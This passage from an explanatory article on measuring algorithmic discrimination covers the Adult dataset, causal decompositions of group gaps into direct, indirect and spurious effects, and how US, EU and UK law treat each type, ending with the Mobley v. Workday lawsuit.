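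Adult has 48,842 records, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces to a US government survey of March 1994. Ding, Hardt and colleagues found in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it. Its $50,000 threshold causes other problems too. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. A standard logistic regression was correct for 92.7% of women but only 85% of people overall, even though models often do worse for disadvantaged groups.

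Ding and colleagues traced the original survey, recovered the exact incomes and varied the threshold for a high earner from $6,000 to $70,000. The gap between men and women changed substantially with the threshold. The accuracy a model lost when it had to classify men and women as high earners at the same rate also changed substantially, and was much larger at around $25,000 than at $50,000. If a repair reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult, the threshold may therefore explain that result more than the repair does.

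Adult also doesn't record individual pay decisions. Thousands of employers set these people's pay, and the dataset doesn't identify any of them. Even a perfect split of the gap into explainable and unexplainable parts would only describe the 1994 labour market as a whole. One employer could have discriminated heavily while another didn't discriminate at all, and the split wouldn't show it.

### When the explanation is itself a result of discrimination

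The main objection to the method is that the explanatory attribute may itself be partly a result of discrimination. For example, women may work fewer hours because they prefer to, because they do most of the childcare, or because employers give the full-time jobs to men. If an attribute is partly a result of the thing under study, holding it equal hides some of the effect, so economists call it a "bad control".

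Suppose 100 men and 100 women ask an employer for full-time work. The employer gives it to 80 of the men and 40 of the women, with no good reason for the difference, and the others work part-time. Later, half of the full-time workers and a tenth of the part-time workers get a bonus, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers with a bonus | 40 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| Part-time workers with a bonus | 2 of 20 | 6 of 60 |
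| All workers with a bonus | 42 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

With hours as the explanatory attribute, all 16 points of the gap are explainable. But if the employer had given out full-time work fairly, there would have been no gap. The result could also hide unfairness in the bonuses. If the women had to be better than the men to get full-time work, the full-time women are better workers on average, and giving them only the same chance of a bonus as the full-time men undervalues their work.

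The objection also applies to Berkeley. Bickel and colleagues thought the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the overall gap seemed to come from screening at earlier stages of education. If schools had steered girls away from mathematics, the choice of department explains why Berkeley admitted fewer women, but it doesn't show that the women had an equal chance. Choosing the explanatory attribute sets the reference qualification, in the terms used for systemic discrimination.

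Žliobaitė and colleagues write that in general there is "no objective truth" about which attribute is the more reasonable explanation, and they leave the choice to the law or to experts. In their opinion, working hours seem a valid reason for different pay and being a wife or husband may not be, but the formula can be used with either. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, the chapter that the survey cites, also assume that the law or experts have specified which factors can serve as explanations. In their example, more men than women might have degrees, which could explain why an employer hires more men.

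The division of labour in that reply is reasonable. A programmer shouldn't decide alone what counts as a good reason for paying women less, and the formula at least requires somebody to name the reason. But an expert's approval of a reason doesn't change what caused the difference. Approving working hours may be right for a payroll system, since people who work longer should normally earn more, but wrong for the employer in the bonus example, who decided how long everyone worked. Before relying on the explainable part, an auditor has to find out whether the organisation under audit helped produce the attribute that explains it.

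Researchers can also disagree about whether an attribute justifies a gap or leaks information about a protected attribute. Barach tested an auditing method on the Adult dataset, treating education, weekly hours and type of employer as "merit" attributes and sex, race and age group as protected ones. Correcting the decisions that depended on the protected attributes narrowed the gap, but not enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, because the merit attributes still carried information about the protected ones. Barach reports this as a limitation of the audit. Under the 2011 method, however, the part of the remaining gap that is due to working hours is explainable, and a repair should not remove it.

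## Dividing one group difference among the types

The 2011 formula separates the justified part of a gap from the rest, but it doesn't show how much of the rest comes from the protected attribute itself and how much from a proxy. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses a causal diagram to measure the two separately.

### Three paths from race to a loan

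An arrow in a causal diagram means that one attribute directly affects another. In Zhang and colleagues' example, three causal paths lead from an applicant's race to a bank's decision:

- Race → loan. The bank takes race itself into account, which is direct discrimination.
- Race → postcode → loan. Race affects where people live, and the bank uses the postcode without a good reason. This is indirect discrimination.
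- Race → income → loan. Race affects what people earn, and the bank may reasonably refuse people with low incomes. This part is explainable.

The acceptance gap mixes all three. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues use the path-specific effect. For group B, it is the change in the chance of a loan if race worked as it does for group A along the chosen path, and as it does for group B along every other path:

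effect along path π = P(+ | do(A along π, B elsewhere)) − P(+ | do(B))

The "do" means that the calculation sets a person's group instead of observing it.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the North, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes. A low-income applicant from group B who lives in the South has a 20% chance of getting a loan. Living in the North adds 20 percentage points, a high income adds 30, and belonging to group A adds 10. The bank then approves 64% of group A and 36% of group B.

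| Path | Calculation | Part of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race → loan | 10 for everyone | 10 |
| Race → postcode → loan | (80% − 20%) × 20 | 12 |
| Race → income → loan | (60% − 40%) × 30 | 6 |
| All paths | 64 − 36 | 28 |

An auditor who doesn't know the bank's rule can estimate the direct part from past decisions:

direct effect = sum over all files x of [P(+ | A, x) − P(+ | B, x)] × P(x | B)

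The auditor compares the groups' approval rates among people with identical files, then averages the differences over the files of people in group B. This is an attribute-swap test on past records instead of on the model.

Separating the paths can reveal discrimination even when there is no gap between the groups' outcomes. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, give an example with ten job candidates. The five from the disadvantaged race average 4.0 on their education and interview marks, compared with 2.1 for the others. A ranking by these marks alone puts most of the disadvantaged candidates at the top. If the employer adds two points for belonging to the favoured race, the two groups end up evenly mixed, and comparing group shares would not reveal the discrimination.

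### Parts that don't add up

The three parts add up to 28 because each advantage has the same effect on everyone. If the bank instead gave group A its 10-point bonus only in the North, it would approve 62% of group A and still 36% of group B, a gap of 26 points.

| | Starting from group B | Starting from group A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 8 |
| Through postcode | 12 | 18 |
| Through income | 6 | 6 |
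| Sum | 20 | 32 |

Treating group B's applicants as members of group A would help only the 20% who live in the North, so the direct part is 2 points. Moving group B's applicants to group A's districts without changing how the bank treats them would add 12 points. The 6 points missing from the first column are ones group B would gain only if both things changed. The second column counts those 6 points twice, because group A would lose them if its applicants were either treated as members of group B or moved to group B's districts.

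Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, make the parts add up to the total difference by measuring the direct effect from one group and the indirect effects from the other. Depending on which group is used for which, the difference of 26 splits into 2 direct and 24 indirect, or 8 direct and 18 indirect. Both splits are correct, so an auditor has to state which group the calculation started from.

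### When the records can't give an answer

Some path-specific effects can't be worked out from past records, however many there are. Suppose that income also affects where people can afford to live, which adds a fourth path, race → income → postcode → loan. Zhang and colleagues would count this path as indirect discrimination because it passes through the postcode, but race → income → loan remains explainable.

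To measure the indirect part alone, the auditor would have to use two incomes for each applicant from group B. The income they would have had in group A would determine where they would live, and their actual income would go into the bank's assessment. No record shows both incomes for the same person. An attribute in this position is called a "recanting witness", and Zhang and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that records are sufficient to measure the indirect effect only if there is no such attribute. The direct effect never has this problem, because no attribute lies between race and the decision on the direct path.

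An organisation can still remove a path it can't measure. Zhang and colleagues' method deletes the arrow into the decision from any attribute that completes such a path. In this example, the bank would stop using postcodes and keep using income.

### Results from two censuses

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset and the 2001 Dutch census. Software inferred most of the arrows from statistical patterns. The researchers specified only a rough order in time. Attributes fixed at birth, such as sex, age and native country, came first, then education and marital status, then everything else. For Adult, they also reduced each attribute to two values, because computing time rises steeply with the number of values. They treated marital status as the illegitimate proxy in both datasets.

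| Dataset | Favourable outcome | Direct effect of sex | Indirect effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census | High-income occupation | 0.220 | 0.001 |

In the Adult dataset, closing the difference between women and men along the direct path alone would raise women's chance of a high income by 2.5 percentage points. Giving them men's pattern of marital status would raise it by 17.5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Adult shows significant indirect discrimination and no direct discrimination, and that the Dutch census shows the reverse.

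They find "no direct discrimination" because they ignore effects of 0.05 or less. They attribute this limit to British sex-discrimination legislation of 1975, but the definition of sex discrimination in the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* contains no percentage. Where an employer applies the same requirement to both sexes, one test is whether the proportion of women who can comply is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. The 2010 version of the Act still gave no figure for that phrase. Treating even one woman less favourably because of her sex is direct discrimination under the Act, so it allows no 5% margin.

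Romei and Ruggieri write that UK law mentions the difference between two proportions, but the formal thresholds they list are American. The 0.05 threshold is best read as the researchers' own choice. With a threshold of 0.02, the researchers would have found direct discrimination in the Adult dataset too.

### Repairing the decisions

The repair changes only the last step in the diagram, the chance of a favourable decision for each combination of its direct causes. A program finds the change that alters the data least while bringing the direct and indirect effects down to 0.05 or less. It then generates a new training dataset. The repair reduced the indirect effect in the Adult dataset to 0.049 and the direct effect in the Dutch dataset to 0.050, so it lowers these effects to about the threshold without removing them entirely.

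Zhang and colleagues compared their repair with the two 2011 techniques and with disparate impact removal, which alters the other inputs until a person's sex can no longer be inferred from them. They trained models on each repaired version of Adult and measured the effects in the models' predictions for new people. The table gives the results in percentage points for one of the two kinds of model. The other kind gave nearly the same figures. A negative number means the effect favours women.

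| Method | Direct | Indirect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' repair | 2.3 | 4.1 | 80.5% |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.5 | 16.7 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | −12.4 | 27.1 | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling | −5.1 | 19.2 | 76.6% |

Disparate impact removal succeeded on the training data, leaving an indirect effect of 5.0 points, but it distorted those data more than four times as much as Zhang and colleagues' repair did. The indirect effect returned in the predictions, probably because the inputs for new people had not been modified.

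The comparison is unfair to the 2011 techniques, which are designed to keep the part of a gap that an approved attribute explains. If marital status is approved as an explanation, the techniques should leave the path through it unchanged, but this test counts that as a failure.

### One column, opposite labels

Žliobaitė and colleagues tried each attribute in the Adult dataset in turn as the explanatory one. When they used marital status, a large part of the gap between men and women became explainable. They warned that equalising the two sexes' overall rates would discriminate against men. Zhang and colleagues instead call the difference that passes through marital status indirect discrimination and remove most of it.

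Both papers find that marital status accounts for much of the gap, but the 2011 paper treats it as a justification, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as an illegitimate proxy. Neither method can determine which view is right. The 2011 paper leaves the choice of explanatory attributes to the law or to experts, and Zhang and colleagues' program takes its list of illegitimate proxies from the user.

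Criado and colleagues treated marital status as a protected attribute, and their program reported a separate violation because married people were disproportionately unlikely to have low incomes. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) instead used marital status to divide the women into two groups. After allowing for characteristics such as education, it found that married women had an advantage of 1.2%, while other women faced discrimination of 20.2%. It adds that marital status "intuitively should not affect income".

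That intuition only partly supports Zhang and colleagues. Married people may be older and more experienced on average, and an employer may pay for experience. Their definition also covers every path that passes through marital status. If marriage affects how many hours women work, and hours affect income, the effect of those hours counts as indirect discrimination, even though the 2019 survey uses working hours as its example of a good explanation.

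The 17.5 points may also misrepresent American society. In 1994, every legal marriage in the United States joined a man and a woman, so about as many women as men were married. Sex could therefore have had little effect on income through marriage rates in the population as a whole. A large effect in Adult, where only a third of the people are women, suggests that the dataset contains too few married women. In the Dutch census, the effect through marital status was almost zero.

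### Differences with no causal path

Zhang, Wu and Wu assume that nothing else in the diagram affects the protected attribute. That is doubtful for some attributes, and Zhang and Bareinboim give religion as an example. They imagine a society where education makes people less religious, and a company that hires only highly educated people. The company ends up hiring non-believers and rejecting believers. The hiring gap is as large as it can be because education affects both religion and hiring, but religion has no direct or indirect effect on the decision.

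Zhang and Bareinboim call this a spurious effect. It is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone's religion had the same influence on the decision, because the groups also differ in something that comes before religion. In a simulation of the example, the standard measures of direct, indirect and total effects were at or near zero, and the spurious effect accounted for the entire gap.

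The distinction matters for deciding what to change. In another of their simulations, the gap was 35.2 points. Blocking the direct path would have left a gap of 27.7 points, blocking the indirect path 30.6, and blocking the spurious path only 12.1. In a third simulation, the gap was below one point, although there were direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each in opposite directions. That result would fail the standard used in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), which requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero.

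"Spurious" sounds harmless, but Zhang and Bareinboim still count such effects as a kind of indirect discrimination unless there is a good reason for them. Others draw the opposite conclusion. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built a tool that calculates these effects and has a language model write up the results. They ran it on Adult with two different diagrams:

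| | First diagram | Second diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes placed before the effect of sex | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Attributes placed on a path from sex to income | Hours | Hours, occupation |
| Gap between men and women | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Spurious effect | Part of the remainder | 16.8 points |

Under the first diagram, most of the gap looks like direct discrimination. Under the second, 97% of it is spurious, and Berarducci and colleagues write that there is "no substantial discrimination". The second result depends on placing "relationship" before sex in the diagram. But the values of "relationship" include husband and wife, and a married person's sex determines which of the two is recorded, so the arrow should run from sex to relationship. That would put the effect on an indirect path, and an auditor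 would have to decide whether that path is acceptable, as with marital status.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the three-way split to generative models. It compares the gap in a model's output with the gap in the real world, and calculates how much the direct, indirect and spurious parts each contribute to the difference between the two gaps. An auditor could use this to tell whether a model has reproduced an existing disparity or added a new one, even if the gaps are the same size.

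### Uncertain diagrams and missing causes

These contradictory results for Adult support the most common objection to causal measures, that nobody knows the right diagram. Lam argues that earlier causal work failed to produce valid diagrams because it left out political disagreement. People who blame group differences on outside circumstances believe that bias affects qualifications before anyone makes a decision, while people who blame the individual's behaviour see no bias there. Lam draws a separate diagram for each belief, which makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't resolve it.

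Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a simpler diagram that needs fewer assumptions. The analyst sorts the other attributes into those that lie on a path from the protected attribute to the decision and those that don't, and can ignore the arrows within each set. This helps when the sorting is obvious. But Berarducci and colleagues used this diagram, and a questionable choice about one attribute made most of a gap count as a spurious effect.

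Plečko and Bareinboim also point out that purely statistical measures can't distinguish the mechanisms behind a gap, even with unlimited data. The 2011 formula doesn't require a diagram, but someone still has to choose the explanatory attribute. Dividing a gap requires assumptions about causes, and a diagram at least lets other people see which assumptions to dispute. It is sensible to report the result for every diagram that a reasonable critic might draw.

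Even a good diagram can omit a common cause. Suppose rich parents pay for their children's education, which raises the children's income, and also guarantee their loans. If the bank doesn't record anything about parents, some high-income applicants will seem to get loans because of their income when they got them because of the guarantee. The auditor will then overestimate the explainable part. An unrecorded attribute can also inflate the direct effect, which includes everything the listed attributes don't account for.

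*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) describes the direct effect of ADHD as the disparity that would remain if students with and without the condition had the same background and took part equally in activities such as science clubs. Teachers' prejudice could cause such a disparity, but so could difficulty concentrating in an exam. Similarly, a direct effect of sex in census data doesn't prove that any employer considered sex.

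Experiments avoid some of the problems caused by hidden causes. In a name-swap audit, the auditor chooses the name, so no hidden cause can affect it. Where an experiment isn't possible, an analyst can give a range instead of a single figure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for direct, indirect and spurious effects. A range may be too wide to settle a case, but it shows how much an exact figure depends on assumptions.

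Average effects can also obscure individual harm, because the same path can help some people and hurt others. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes that most existing work measures average effects, and instead tries to bound how many individuals are worse off through the direct path and through indirect ones.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

A deeper objection is that it may not make sense to treat race or sex as a single cause. Romei and Ruggieri describe race as a social construct with little consensus on its meaning. If race consists partly of how a society has treated people, including where it has let them live, it's unclear what it would mean to change an applicant's race and nothing else. It also becomes harder to distinguish race → loan from race → postcode → loan, because the neighbourhood is no longer a separate effect of race.

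For the direct path, there is a convincing reply. Zhang and colleagues interpret the direct effect as what would happen if the bank were told to treat Black applicants as white. This requires changing only what the bank believes about an applicant's race, not the race itself. Auditors change an employer's belief in the same way when they change the name on a résumé.

The reply doesn't work as well for indirect paths. The calculation for those paths depends on where group B's applicants would live if their race had affected their housing as it affects group A's. No experiment with a bank can show that, because it would require different landlords, lenders and schools over many years. Zhang and Bareinboim say they are concerned with how natural variation in the protected attribute affects outcomes, not with what would happen if someone controlled it. That fits how discrimination works in practice,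 but their formulas still compare people with what would have happened to them in the other group. An indirect effect of 12 points is therefore more useful as evidence that a proxy matters than as an exact forecast of how group B's applicants would have fared in group A.

### Statistical and systemic discrimination on the diagram

Direct, indirect and explainable discrimination each correspond to a whole path, while statistical and systemic discrimination are reasons why particular arrows exist. Lam places systemic discrimination on the arrow from the protected attribute to people's qualifications, before any decision, and direct discrimination on the arrow from the attribute to the decision. The last arrow on a path may exist because of statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses race, or a stand-in for it, to predict something about the applicant.

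| Path | Statistical if | Systemic if |
|---|---|---|
| Race → loan | The bank uses the average default rate of each race | The bank's written policy requires it |
| Race → postcode → loan | The bank uses the neighbours' default rate | Earlier lenders or landlords kept the groups apart |
| Race → income → loan | Usually not, because income is a fact about the applicant | Employers underpaid one group |
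| Parents' wealth, which differs by race, → loan | The bank uses the average for people with similar parents | Earlier lenders refused the parents |

In the first row, "systemic" has the survey's meaning, a policy within an organisation, and in the other three it has the economists' meaning, discrimination in an earlier decision. The last row describes what Zhang and Bareinboim call a spurious effect, because an applicant's race didn't cause the parents' wealth, but the effect can still result from discrimination against the parents.

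A path can also pass through a faulty measurement. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies the method to treatment that depends on pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. If the device is less accurate on darker skin, race affects treatment through the reading, even if doctors treat patients with the same reading alike. The path is indirect, and it arises because the signal is less reliable for one group, as Aigner and Cain described for test scores.

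The 12 points that pass through postcode can be indirect, statistical and systemic at once, so an auditor who added up figures for all six types could count those points three times. An auditor can divide the gap only by path, and the division is neat only when the effects don't interact.

The two main papers also use "indirect" differently. Zhang, Wu and Wu apply it only to paths through an unjustified attribute, so a path can't be both indirect and explainable. For Zhang and Bareinboim, every path through another attribute is indirect, and some of those paths may be acceptable.

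Explainable and systemic discrimination can overlap in the loan diagram. Zhang, Wu and Wu call the income path explainable because some racial groups in the data "tend to be under-paid". If employers underpaid them because of their race, the 6 points that pass through income are systemic as well as explainable.

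## How the law treats each type

Courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mainly decide whether a bank or employer treated someone worse because of a protected attribute, or applied a neutral rule that put a protected group at a disadvantage. The answer determines which defences are available. Courts don't have a separate rule for each of the six types.

| Type | US employment law | EU and UK law |
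|---|---|---|
| Direct | Disparate treatment, with a few narrow exceptions | Direct discrimination, generally with no possible justification |
| Indirect | Disparate impact, unless the rule is a business necessity and no equally effective alternative has less impact | Indirect discrimination, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
| Statistical | Treatment if the rule uses the protected attribute, possibly impact if it uses a proxy | Direct or indirect, on the same basis |
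| Systemic | A large case, in which the EEOC still has to prove treatment or impact | No separate category |
| Explainable | Lawful only if the explanation is a valid defence | The same |
| Unexplainable | Possible evidence of a violation, but not proof | The same |

Some unfair decisions fall outside the table. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, imagine a lender that rejects people for using an Android phone because iPhone owners tend to be richer. UK law doesn't protect people from discrimination for being poor, so a rejected applicant would have a case only if the rule also disadvantaged a protected group, such as an ethnic minority.

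### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these traits, as iTutorGroup's alleged age limits did. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), a US plaintiff must show either intent or a rule that explicitly uses the trait, so few cases against trained models qualify as disparate treatment. An employer can defend an explicit rule based on sex, religion or national origin, but not race, if the job really requires it, as with the film company that wants a man for a male role.

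Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required workers to have a high school diploma and pass a general intelligence test. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school, and employees without diplomas were already doing the work satisfactorily. The lower courts found that Duke Power hadn't meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the requirements were still unlawful, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

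Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is critical of the doctrine, sets out how a case now proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
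3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The earlier loan examples show how the third step might apply to a trained model. If district doesn't help predict repayment, a bank can remove it from the model without making its predictions worse, so a less discriminatory alternative exists. Removing income led to many more defaults, so a plaintiff couldn't call a model without income equally effective.

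### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 45/60, or 75%, which is below the threshold. Three more hires from group B would raise the ratio to 80%, which is enough to pass.

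The guidelines allow exceptions for ratios both below and above 80%. An employer that hires 12 of 20 people from group A and 9 of 20 from group B also has a ratio of 75%, but chance could easily produce that difference. An employer with 10,000 applicants from each group that hires 50% of one and 45% of the other has a ratio of 90%, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap, and agencies may still treat it as adverse impact if it also matters in practice. Sargeant and Magnusson criticise computer scientists who treat the 80% line as a legal definition of discrimination.

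The ratio is also insensitive when most people pass. If a screening program accepts 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is high, at 92%, even though the program rejects people from group B five times as often.

Rejected candidates can sue over a biased screening tool even if later stages of hiring even out the results. Under the guidelines, agencies usually won't examine one component if the whole process has no adverse impact, but this limit applies only to the agencies. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a higher share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates overall. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals, and a good overall result doesn't help someone the test has already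 excluded.

### Accurate averages can be unlawful

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay nearly 15% more than men into its pension fund. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and nobody disputed the figures. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the higher contributions violated Title VII. Many women don't live as long as the average man, but the department had charged them more because women as a group live longer.

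Under the ruling, an employer can't use the group mean in Phelps's formula when the group is women, even if that mean is accurate. The ruling also shows that explainable discrimination can be illegal, since the department lost even though life expectancy explained the difference in contributions.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). EU law had let insurers charge men and women different prices if reliable statistics supported the difference. The court struck down that exception from December 2012, even though, as Weerts and colleagues note, gender helps predict claims.

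The ruling doesn't prevent every price difference between men and women. Weerts and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women tend to drive more safely and claim less. A model that no longer receives a driver's sex might use part-time work as a stand-in. Part-time work is a neutral criterion, so the insurer can try to justify using it. There are also still exceptions for other traits. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK financial firms may still use age to price risk. Whether a company may act on an accurate average therefore depends on the trait and the industry.

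An unexplained gap isn't automatically illegal. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), most workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, while most workers in the company's better jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this disparity wasn't enough, because the workers had to identify the practice that caused it. For the same reason, the unexplained part of the income gap in the Adult dataset couldn't make any one employer liable.

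### What the EEOC has to prove in a systemic case

"Systemic" describes the reach of a case, so the EEOC must prove more than that a problem is widespread. It must show either that the employer engaged in a "pattern or practice" of disparate treatment or that a company-wide rule or test has a disparate impact. A pattern or practice means that discrimination was the employer's normal way of operating, rather than a few isolated acts. Statistics can help prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

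US law only partly covers systemic discrimination in the economists' sense, in which one organisation passes on the effects of another's discrimination. In *Griggs*, segregated schools had given Black workers a worse education, and Duke Power's diploma rule turned that disadvantage into worse jobs. The workers could challenge that rule. But if few Black people apply for a job because of how schools treated them, and the employer's own practices don't add to the disparity, they have no employer practice to challenge.

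### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law doesn't require intent for either direct or indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that the European Court of Human Rights accepts an indirect discrimination claim based on a policy's effects unless the policy has an "objective and reasonable" justification. To be justified, the policy must have a legitimate aim, and the harm must be proportionate to that aim.

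The UK Supreme Court allows an indirectly discriminatory rule only if its aim corresponds to a real need and the rule is both appropriate and necessary. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a shop that hires only tall people so that everyone can reach the high shelves. Reaching the shelves is a legitimate aim, but the rule excludes more women than men and is probably unnecessary, because staff could use stepladders.

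Direct discrimination normally has no such defence, even if the motive is good. In a 2009 case about a Jewish school that selected pupils by descent, the judge Lady Hale wrote that "the law admits of no defence", however benign the people involved. The UK has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and its courts decide how large a disparity must be to matter in each context.

Under UK law, someone who doesn't have the protected attribute but suffers the same disadvantage from a rule can also bring a claim for indirect discrimination. In the two-district example, this could help the members of group A who live in the South.

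Rights against discrimination are hard to enforce when a model makes the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that refuses a customer a loan through its website. The customer doesn't learn why and can't see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women, which the bank may not know either. The open-ended proportionality test adds to the difficulty because neither side can be sure in advance what a court will accept.

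### When a close proxy counts as direct discrimination

Deleting the protected attribute doesn't rule out a direct discrimination claim in Europe. The Court of Justice has long treated refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination. Similarly, if a country doesn't let same-sex couples marry, a credit model that rewards marriage discriminates directly by sexual orientation. Lawyers disagree about how closely a proxy must match the protected attribute for its use to count as direct discrimination.

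UK courts ask for an "exact correspondence" between the disadvantage and the protected characteristic. The leading case, *James v Eastleigh*, concerned a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay and a woman of 61 did not. The rule didn't disadvantage all men, but everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man, which was enough to meet the test. Sargeant and Magnusson adopt this test in their account of how UK law applies to models.

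Weerts and colleagues argue that the EU test for direct discrimination is broader. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an employer's ban on every visible sign of political, philosophical or religious belief isn't direct discrimination, because anyone may hold such beliefs. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs can be, because some religions require a head covering. This is so even though the narrower ban also affects people outside those religions, such as someone wearing a huge political badge.

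The EU test also has limits. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification. The Court of Justice ruled that country of birth can be separated from ethnic origin.

Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for a model. The first, proxy capacity, is whether an input or combination of inputs is inextricably linked to the protected attribute. The second, proxy use, is whether that input or combination significantly influences the result. For example, a photograph may reveal skin colour, but a model that processes it doesn't necessarily use skin colour in its decision. An auditor can test for proxy use by changing the proxy and checking whether the score changes, just as the attribute-swap test does with the attribute itself.

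Weerts and colleagues tried the first test on the Adult dataset. They think the values "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column are almost certainly close enough substitutes for sex, because a husband would have been recorded differently if his sex were different. Everyone from Laos in the data is listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 such people. After *Jyske Finans*, a court would also be unlikely to accept a country as a direct substitute for race.

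Combinations of attributes are harder to assess. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Anyone who attended it and is above a certain age must be male, though attendance alone doesn't prove this. A trained model could find many such combinations without its developer noticing, and it's unclear how complicated a combination courts would consider.

The answer matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination but usually not direct discrimination. In the two-district example, if all of group B and nobody else lived in the South, the district would match the group exactly, and the bank might have no defence even if the district predicted repayment. If 1% of each group lived in the other district, the match would no longer be exact, and the bank could try to justify its model under the UK test. Yet the surviving gap would fall only from 20 points to 19.2.

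Such a sharp boundary seems arbitrary for trained models, which often combine several imperfect proxies. But a much looser test could deny a defence to a lender or agency whose input does predict what it needs to know. DUO's distance rule would probably count as indirect discrimination under either test, since many students of Dutch origin also lived near their parents.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, in a California federal court in February 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports that Mobley blames the software for keeping him out of more than 100 jobs.

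Workday wasn't the employer for any of those jobs, so Mobley first had to show that the anti-discrimination statutes applied to it. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday didn't find workers for employers. But she accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley had alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role, deciding which applicants to reject, to its software.

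Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability continue. Mobley therefore has to show that Workday's tools caused a disparity, but not that anyone at the company wanted to exclude him.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The approval was only preliminary, so Workday can still argue that employers used the tools too differently for one case to cover them all.

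Lin ruled on an expanded version of the lawsuit on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026) reports these results:

| Claim or argument | Ruling |
|---|---|
| California law can't apply to applicants elsewhere who seek jobs outside the state | Rejected, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters |
| The software screens people out through signs of disability, such as gaps in employment | The claim continues |
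| The software discriminates against Asian American applicants | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs added the claim improperly |

The disability claim is about gaps in employment history, which can act as a proxy for disability. If someone stopped working during an illness, a model can mark them down for the gap without receiving any medical information. But people also stop work to study or raise children, so the proxy isn't exact.

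Workday calls the claims false and says that its technology considers only qualifications, not race, age or disability. If true, that is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact. Workday also says that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, which is more relevant to disparate impact. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

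### The federal retreat from disparate impact

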